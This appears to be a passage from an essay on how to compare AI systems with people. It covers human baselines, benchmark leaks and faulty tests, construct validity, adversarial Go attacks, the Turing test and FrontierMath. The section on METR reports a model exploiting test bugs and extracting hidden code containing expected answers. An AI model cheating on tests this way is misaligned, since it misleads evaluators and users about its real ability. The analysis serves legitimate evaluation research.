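These differences affect what a result means. On most of the tasks in *AppSci-Bench*, the AI agent did worse than the stronger of the two people, but both people could use an AI assistant, so the result doesn't show how they would have done without one. Pay can also affect results. The biologists in *ABC-Bench* received $200 for each task they finished, whether it took them one hour or the full five, which gave them a reason to hurry.

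The choice of statistic can also determine whether a model outperforms people. *ABC-Bench* compares models with the experts' average score, while *TasteVal* compares them with the best human attempt at each task. If two experts try a task and each is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100, each will score 50 on average, but the better of their two scores will average about 67. A model that always scored 60 would beat the average expert but usually lose to the better attempt.

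Readers can allow for such choices only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also justify using any human statistic other than the average or the one they use for the model, and those without a human baseline must explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from the spring of 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. The reports came out before the standard, so they show what developers did without it.

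### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Even with a perfect human baseline, a comparison is not useful if the model has already seen the answers. *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The later problems may have been harder, but a sharp fall in performance at that date suggests that the model remembered some of the earlier ones.

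SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, had both leaked questions and faulty marking. It consists of 500 problems based on faults that programmers had reported and fixed in public projects. The model receives the report and the unfixed code, which it has to repair, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

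They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. The most common fault, in 35.5%, was that the tests required details that the problem didn't specify. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

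OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt three models from different companies to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the wording or the published fix for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when GPT-5 had given it only the problem's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled a setting from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the problem did not.

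The audit makes high scores hard to interpret. About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a programmer who solved every problem except those would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. A model that scored 90% would probably have relied partly on memory, and a talented programmer new to the projects could not match that score. A model with no memory of the projects would look less capable than it was.

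OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro have serious faults. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 such problems, and human engineers found 249.

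Some of these faults raise scores because the tests are too lax and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems. By their count, about another quarter of the benchmark has faults that could make a correct solution fail. The best models still passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so they must have passed some of those problems, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by reproducing a fix from their training data.

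A company has an interest in calling a test broken when its own models fail, but OpenAI's audits are more believable because they also cast doubt on its models' successes.

### How to count cheating

A model can also do well by breaking the rules, and how testers count this can change the result enormously. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon on programming tasks. A model with a horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

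In June 2026, METR (2026) published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same set of attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (cheating attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

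Whether to count cheating as failure or success depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who wants to use the model as a programmer should count it as failure, because a program that passes the tests without doing its job is useless. But this rule may understate the model's capability, since a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it properly. Counting cheating as success measures something closer to power, meaning the ability to get a result by any means.

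Harding and Sharadin's account of capability favours the middle rule, because a model that steals the answer is not attempting the task. But that rule may leave too few attempts. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the set take people 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

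### What the test measures

Even if the newspaper is right that the model is more capable than chemists at answering chemistry questions, the columnist's conclusion depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. An English vocabulary test may be a reasonable guide to the intelligence of children who grew up speaking English, but for a child who started learning English last month, it mostly measures how much English she has learned.

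Tests designed for people can lose their validity in a similar way when machines take them. The Yale Review essay points out that such tests depend on the test-taker not having memorised large parts of the internet. Chollet also argued that skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. Psychologists have spent decades checking what test scores predict in people, but researchers can't assume that the same score predicts the same things in a machine.

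A machine that does well on a test may not have the ability the test is named for. Mitchell's *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a neural network that could tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. Doctors often put a ruler beside a malignant lesion to measure it, and the network had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Mitchell calls this shortcut learning. The network would have been much less useful for patients whose doctors had no ruler.

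The columnist's test also has to measure different things depending on whose definition of intelligence he uses. Legg and Hutter would want results from many other kinds of task, Chollet would want a record of how much help the model needed, and Block would want evidence of how it produced its answers.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists face similar problems when they compare adults with babies or animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends borrowing the psychologists' distinction between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when it has to show that knowledge (performance). Competence is close to capability, but it refers to the internal knowledge that explains why a system succeeds.

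A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but in experiments with puppet shows they stare longer at objects that seem to float. They expect objects to fall, and probably drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

Other failures reflect a real lack of ability. Chimpanzees who grow up among people don't learn to speak, but this might only show that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked the ability.

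Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: limit machines as people are limited, limit people as machines are limited, and adapt the task to each. Image-recognition programs sometimes label a meaningless pattern "armadillo", but they have to choose from a fixed list, whereas a person can say that the picture shows nothing. In 2019, Firestone and a colleague limited people in the same way by giving them similar labels to choose from. Participants picked the machine's answer more often than expected by chance.

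Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. They rightly doubt that a good score shows competence, but too readily assume that a bad score shows the lack of it. Many other things can cause a failure:

- The test may demand something irrelevant. Language models are often better at grammar when researchers check which of two sentences a model finds more probable than when they ask it which is better English.
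- The model may not have had enough computation. Some models fail a problem when they have to answer at once and solve it when they can write out more reasoning first.
- Another process may interfere. A small network trained to add numbers in a circle, like hours on a clock, had already developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still spoiled some of its results.

Unequal preparation can reverse the result of a comparison. In one study, people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in long nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples in 2023, they did as well as people or better.

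Such explanations can become excuses, because anyone can blame a failure on some obstacle. The best check is to remove the obstacle, as Lampinen did, and see whether the model succeeds. This doesn't always settle whether the model has the ability. Some language models that solved letter puzzles with the usual alphabet did much worse with a scrambled one. Their defenders replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. If a model succeeds with the tool, defenders can say it could reason by analogy all along, while critics can say the tool did part of the reasoning.

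Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it succeeds by a different method from ours. They think competence requires a general method, but not necessarily a human one. Like Block, they deny competence to a machine that only looks up stored answers. Researchers can easily be wrong about which methods a task needs. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that a visual reasoning task might not require feedback mechanisms, although earlier work had suggested it did.

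Critics can also set the human standard too high. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", judging other creatures and machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. For example, a critic may say that a model that gets 5% of grammar questions wrong doesn't know the rules, even though people also make mistakes on difficult sentences. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that if we attribute people's mistakes to tiredness or poor memory, we may need to make similar allowances for a model. Testing people on the same sentences would at least show how many mistakes they make.

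### Altered problems

One way to examine a high score is to change the questions slightly and see whether the answers change as they should. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with grade-school arithmetic problems from a benchmark on which leading models had nearly perfect scores. In one set, they added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

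The essay in The Yale Review gives the example of a math problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Every model the researchers tried did worse with such remarks. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the best models at the time, lost about 18 percentage points, and the worst-affected model lost more than 65. By Harding and Sharadin's test, a model that is really working out the number of kiwis should ignore their size. The results suggest that the models sometimes matched the form of a problem to a familiar calculation.

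The experiment had no human baseline, however, and people are also misled by irrelevant details. In a 1979 French study, researchers told primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 pupils, 76 calculated an answer from the numbers. Children learn that every number in a school problem is there to be used, and a model that learned from school problems may have picked up the same habit. The pupils' answers show that they weren't thinking about what the question meant, but not that they couldn't add or that they would calculate ages this way at home.

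The Apple figures don't describe the models of 2026, which are much better at mathematics but still fail in other surprising ways. Mitchell says in her essay that such failures have persisted as the systems have improved, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026 that AI systems still struggled to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably. Claude Opus 5's poor result on one of the Witness puzzle games is another example.

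### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A striking failure of this kind comes from Go, where two players take turns placing stones and capture any of the opponent's stones that they completely surround. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program played many games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from them, and it learned to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

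The attacking program beat KataGo without becoming good at Go, and amateurs easily beat an early version of it. Its main strategy is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then gradually surround the ring from outside. KataGo seems not to detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Giving KataGo more time to look ahead helps only partly. The attacker still won about 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

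People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

Developers have tried to repair the weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each time training a new attacker against the repaired program:

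| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped the new ones. Most of the new attacks also used rings of stones. The repaired programs had apparently learned to recognise particular versions of the trick without learning how to judge rings in general.

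KataGo can still beat the best human players in ordinary games, so it is fair to call it superhuman at those. But its developers had tested it mainly against opponents trying to play well, and those results did not predict how it would do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. Anyone describing its capability therefore has to specify the kind of opponent.

### Missing understanding or a blind spot?

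These errors can be read as a sign that the programs lack understanding. Beginners at Go soon learn that stones with no way out are lost, whatever shape they make. A program that loses a huge ring of stones in game after game doesn't seem to have grasped this, however well it plays otherwise. Tiny changes to a picture can also lead image classifiers, programs that name the objects in pictures, to give absurd answers. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from those errors, comparing the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of handsome facades with nothing behind them.

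Chilson and Schwitzgebel take a different view of the image classifiers. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the tiny changes to the images carry real information that people can't see. A classifier that responds to this information is following a consistent method, though one very different from ours. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, that might look ridiculous to a creature without them, but we don't conclude from these that people lack general intelligence.

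They draw the same conclusion about AI systems in general, that a bizarre failure at one or a few tasks doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. The reply works quite well for Go. The attacker could play a frozen copy of its opponent again and again, an advantage no human player has over another. If someone could play the same champion a million times, and the champion forgot every game, they would probably find some weird strategy that always beat her.

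The comparison with illusions is also less convincing because people can learn to allow for an illusion. Someone who measures two equal lines with a ruler can judge them correctly from then on, even though they still look unequal. Pelrine's opponent kept losing to the same trick because it could not learn between games. Retraining gave later versions of KataGo a chance to learn, but new attackers still beat them with other rings.

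The two readings are compatible if understanding comes in parts. KataGo seems to lack a general grasp of when a ring of stones is safe, which is a real gap in its understanding of Go, but it may still understand other parts of the game. Similarly, the captain's age problem shows that schoolchildren can calculate without thinking about the question, but it doesn't show that they never think. How much a failure counts against a system depends on how many other tasks it fails for the same reason, which we can't learn from a single odd mistake.

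### Predicting success from demands

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has long argued that testers should measure abilities as well as count how many tasks a system completes. An ability, in this sense, explains results on many tasks and predicts results on new ones. If we know someone can lift 50 kilos, we can predict that she will manage a 30-kilo suitcase she has never seen. Her average score on a hundred other suitcases wouldn't help much unless we knew how heavy they were.

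Hernández-Orallo and others applied this idea to language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Their method works as follows:

1. They wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular field. Each runs from 0 to 5 or more.
2. They had GPT-4o use the scales to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.
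3. They recorded which questions each of 15 language models answered correctly, and worked out its ability on each scale. Roughly, this is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time.
4. They trained a program to predict from a new question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in knowledge of chemistry. It will probably fail a problem that requires only easy reasoning (a demand of 2) but depends on an obscure fact about chemistry (a demand of 4). That failure would not be evidence that the model reasons badly. A profile of separate abilities can help explain some uneven results.

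Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the work, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. That figure should be compared with a simple baseline, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would be 80% accurate. The predictions were less accurate for benchmarks the program had not seen in training, but still better than those of methods that used only the text of the questions.

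The ratings also help to check construct validity. One benchmark, drawn from civil service examinations, is meant to test logical reasoning, but the ratings showed that it also requires specialist knowledge. Another is meant to test reasoning about time, but its questions are all of medium difficulty, so it can't distinguish good models from excellent ones.

People wrote the scales and decided what makes a question demanding, which is an important limit of the method. Judging whether a ring of stones is surrounded would get a low rating, since beginners can do it, so nobody could have predicted from the ratings that KataGo might fail. The ratings work best when the same things are difficult for the machine and for people. To compare the model with the chemists in this way, researchers would also have to give people enough of the same questions to measure their abilities. Even with a profile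 for each side, the columnist would still have to explain how he infers intelligence from 18 abilities.

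## When a machine passes the test: correcting the test or moving the goalposts

If a test has leaked questions or faulty marking, like the coding benchmarks OpenAI audited, its users can repair or replace it. But when a machine passes a test of intelligence, people often conclude that the test never measured intelligence. Sometimes they have learned something about the test, and sometimes they are making an excuse, which critics call moving the goalposts. People have had this argument about chess, conversation and mathematics.

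### Hofstadter's prediction about chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program might one day do so, but it would have general intelligence, and it might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry instead.

He had changed his mind by February 1996, when Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he says in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he now believed that a machine could play chess without deep thought, just as something can fly without flapping wings. He ranked music and literature above chess because of their emotional depth.

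The computer scientist Ernest Davis calls Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved" in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry, or even answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won the match by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, which Deep Blue could not do. Davis added that this ability would still matter elsewhere even if a later machine overcame it at chess, as Deep Blue did the following year.

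After that defeat, many commentators said that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, calls this a bad argument because any explanation of intelligence will consist of small steps that are not intelligent themselves. A grandmaster may owe much of her skill to comparing the board with 10,000 positions she has studied, and the right move seems like an insight only because she is unaware of the comparisons. McDermott objects instead that Deep Blue was too narrow, since it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He also compares chess to flying, but unlike Hofstadter he concludes that Deep Blue really did think about chess, just as an aeroplane really does fly.

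### The Turing test of 2025

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested several language models in 2025 with the three-party version of Turing's test. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had to decide after five minutes which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students and others recruited online. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the results:

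| System | Instructions | How often interrogators chose it as the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | To play a particular character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | To play a particular character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No character | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No character | 21% |

Interrogators had to choose which of two participants was the real person, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. When GPT-4.5 played a character, they picked the real person only 27% of the time. Models also passed in a second experiment with 15-minute conversations.

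In two earlier experiments, the interrogator talked to only one partner and judged whether it was human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that interrogators relied mainly on linguistic style (35% of decisions) and social and emotional traits (27%). Bergen now says the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is. He thinks the models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

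### A succession of mathematics tests

Five years ago, OpenAI gave the same simple word problems to a model and to children aged nine to twelve. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2023 the company's best model solved such problems easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and researchers moved on to harder problems.

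One of the hardest sets of math problems was FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI released in 2025. Professional mathematicians wrote its 50 research-level problems, which could take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the best model solved 6.3% of the problems and most leading models solved none. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%.

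In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 and removed another seven, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected set that month, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

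Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set. Some of the increase from 38% to 88% may therefore come from the correction, which probably made the test fairer to machines.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects, has a similar history. Leading models scored below 10% when it came out in January 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 37% that November.

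### Is a passed test spent?

Maguire and colleagues hold that once a machine passes a test, the test is "busted" and no longer provides evidence of intelligence. Nobody knows how hard a test is until machines have tried it, because an intelligent person can pass a good test without being able to tell which tests are good. Hofstadter, for instance, overestimated chess as a test of intelligence. Maguire and colleagues think Turing expected people to keep proposing tests and machines to keep passing them. In 1951 Turing declined to name any human characteristic that a machine could never imitate.

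If a test stops counting as a measure of intelligence whenever a machine passes it, no machine can provide evidence of intelligence by passing a test. In the same way, a school that discounted every exam a pupil passed could not learn from its exams that she was clever.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, consider it dogmatic to respond to each success by predicting a different failure. As Johnson explains, critics have claimed, for example, that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. If models then solve such problems, the critics should become less confident in their claim. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* similarly complains that when IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, people called it a parlour trick.

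People have also lowered the standard for machine intelligence. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI narrowed to what a person could do at a computer when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with physical tasks.

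### How much a pass should count

The two sides disagree partly about evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a machine is intelligent, by whatever definition one has adopted, and that 90% of intelligent systems pass a certain test. How much a pass should raise that chance depends on what share of unintelligent systems also pass, and the two sides disagree about that share.

Of 1,000 such machines, 100 would be intelligent, and 90 of those would pass. If 1% of the 900 unintelligent machines passed, that would add nine, so 90 of the 99 machines that passed would be intelligent, or 91%. If 60% of them passed, that would add 540, and only 90 of 630 would be intelligent, or 14%. In general, the probability that a machine is intelligent, given that it has passed, is

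$$P(\text{intelligent} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

where $p$ is the probability before the test, $a$ is the share of intelligent systems that pass and $b$ is the share of unintelligent systems that pass.

Usually nobody knows $b$ in advance. Suppose Carla is 95% sure that it is 1% and allows a 5% chance that it is 60%, while David thinks the two values are equally likely. Both start with a 10% probability that the machine is intelligent. After it passes, Carla should raise this to 72%, but David should raise it only to 25%. Carla should also become less sure that the test is hard, because a pass is more likely if the test is easy.

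So it can be reasonable to lose some confidence in a test just because a machine has passed it. But Carla can't reasonably give David's answer without independent evidence that an unintelligent system could pass, which she might get by learning how the machine did it.

Searle and Feser deny that running a program could ever make a machine intelligent, so for them $p$ is zero and passing a test can't raise it. They aren't moving the goalposts when they dismiss a pass, because they never accepted that passing could show a machine to be intelligent. But since $p$ is already zero, they also can't count a machine's failures as further evidence for their view.

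In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, Chen and colleagues write, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." Ten passes can be strong evidence even if each is weak. For example, if 90% of intelligent systems and 60% of unintelligent ones pass each test, and the tests are independent, passing all ten would raise a machine's probability of being intelligent from 10% to about 86%. But if an unintelligent machine could pass all ten by remembering the same textbooks, the last nine passes would add very little.

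### Conditions for an honest revision

Someone who proposes a test should say in advance what would count as passing and how much a pass would show. Otherwise she can claim afterwards that she never took the test seriously. Money can also depend on these criteria. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that requires an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". If the panel decided what "most" meant only after seeing the model, the losing side could reasonably object.

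Someone who wants to discard a test after a machine passes it should also identify a shortcut that let the machine pass without the wider ability the test was supposed to indicate. McDermott's argument shows that saying the machine only performs calculations isn't enough, because that would be true of any intelligent computer. The shortcut has to be specific enough to check. For example, researchers could check the network that used rulers to recognise skin cancer by removing the rulers from the pictures and seeing whether its results got worse.

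Finally, any new standard should apply to people too. If intelligence required writing great novels, hardly anyone would be intelligent. Equal scores don't always have to count equally, but a student who has memorised past papers should lose credit just as a model would.

### Judging the three histories

Hofstadter's revision meets the conditions quite well. He published his prediction 17 years before he withdrew it, and he withdrew it before Deep Blue had won a match. There was also independent evidence that Deep Blue used a shortcut. Its designers knew that it relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, and it couldn't answer simple questions about chess, which showed how narrow its ability was. People can't search that many positions, so playing chess well can still be evidence of their intelligence.

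His new standard is less convincing. He said music and literature require a soul, but he did not say how anyone could test for one. Most people also can't compose or write at an artistic level, and nobody concludes from this that they are unintelligent.

The case for revising the Turing test is also strong, because many of the objections came before any machine passed. Shannon and McCarthy described their dictionary machine in 1956, and Jones and Bergen wrote in 2023 that the test had known limits as a measure of intelligence. The 2025 results support these objections. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers told it what sort of person to imitate, which can't have made it twice as intelligent. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the far simpler ELIZA. Some people lost to GPT-4.5 because strangers mistook them for machines, and nobody would call those people unintelligent for that reason.

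But none of this shows that a plainly unintelligent program can pass. ELIZA fooled interrogators less than a quarter of the time, so passing may still be evidence of intelligence, though weak. Maguire and colleagues suggest a harder version of the test, in which teams of experts compete for large prizes by trying to expose the machine. Passing that version would be stronger evidence, because experts would probably know which questions a program relying on shortcuts could not handle.

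The most obvious shortcut on FrontierMath would be to use leaked answers. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems Epoch used for testing, along with their solutions. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised them, it should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 Epoch withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite, with scores of 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the others. The difference may be due to chance, and it isn't direct evidence about Astra, but it doesn't support the suspicion of a leak.

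Later tests suggest that the ability extends to other problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems ten problems and published the human solutions only after the test. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. Astra solved seven problems, and a harness built around it solved nine. This is good evidence that Tier 4 measured real mathematical ability, even though it can no longer rank the best models. It doesn't show that mathematics measures general intelligence, but anyone who believed that before the test would now have to count Astra's score as evidence of its general intelligence.

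Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Requiring good citations is fair, since mathematicians demand them of one another, but a proof can be correct without them.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces an even harder test of 68 problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. That score leaves plenty of room for better models, but it doesn't prove that machines are still worse than people at mathematics, because people had solved none of the problems when the researchers chose them.
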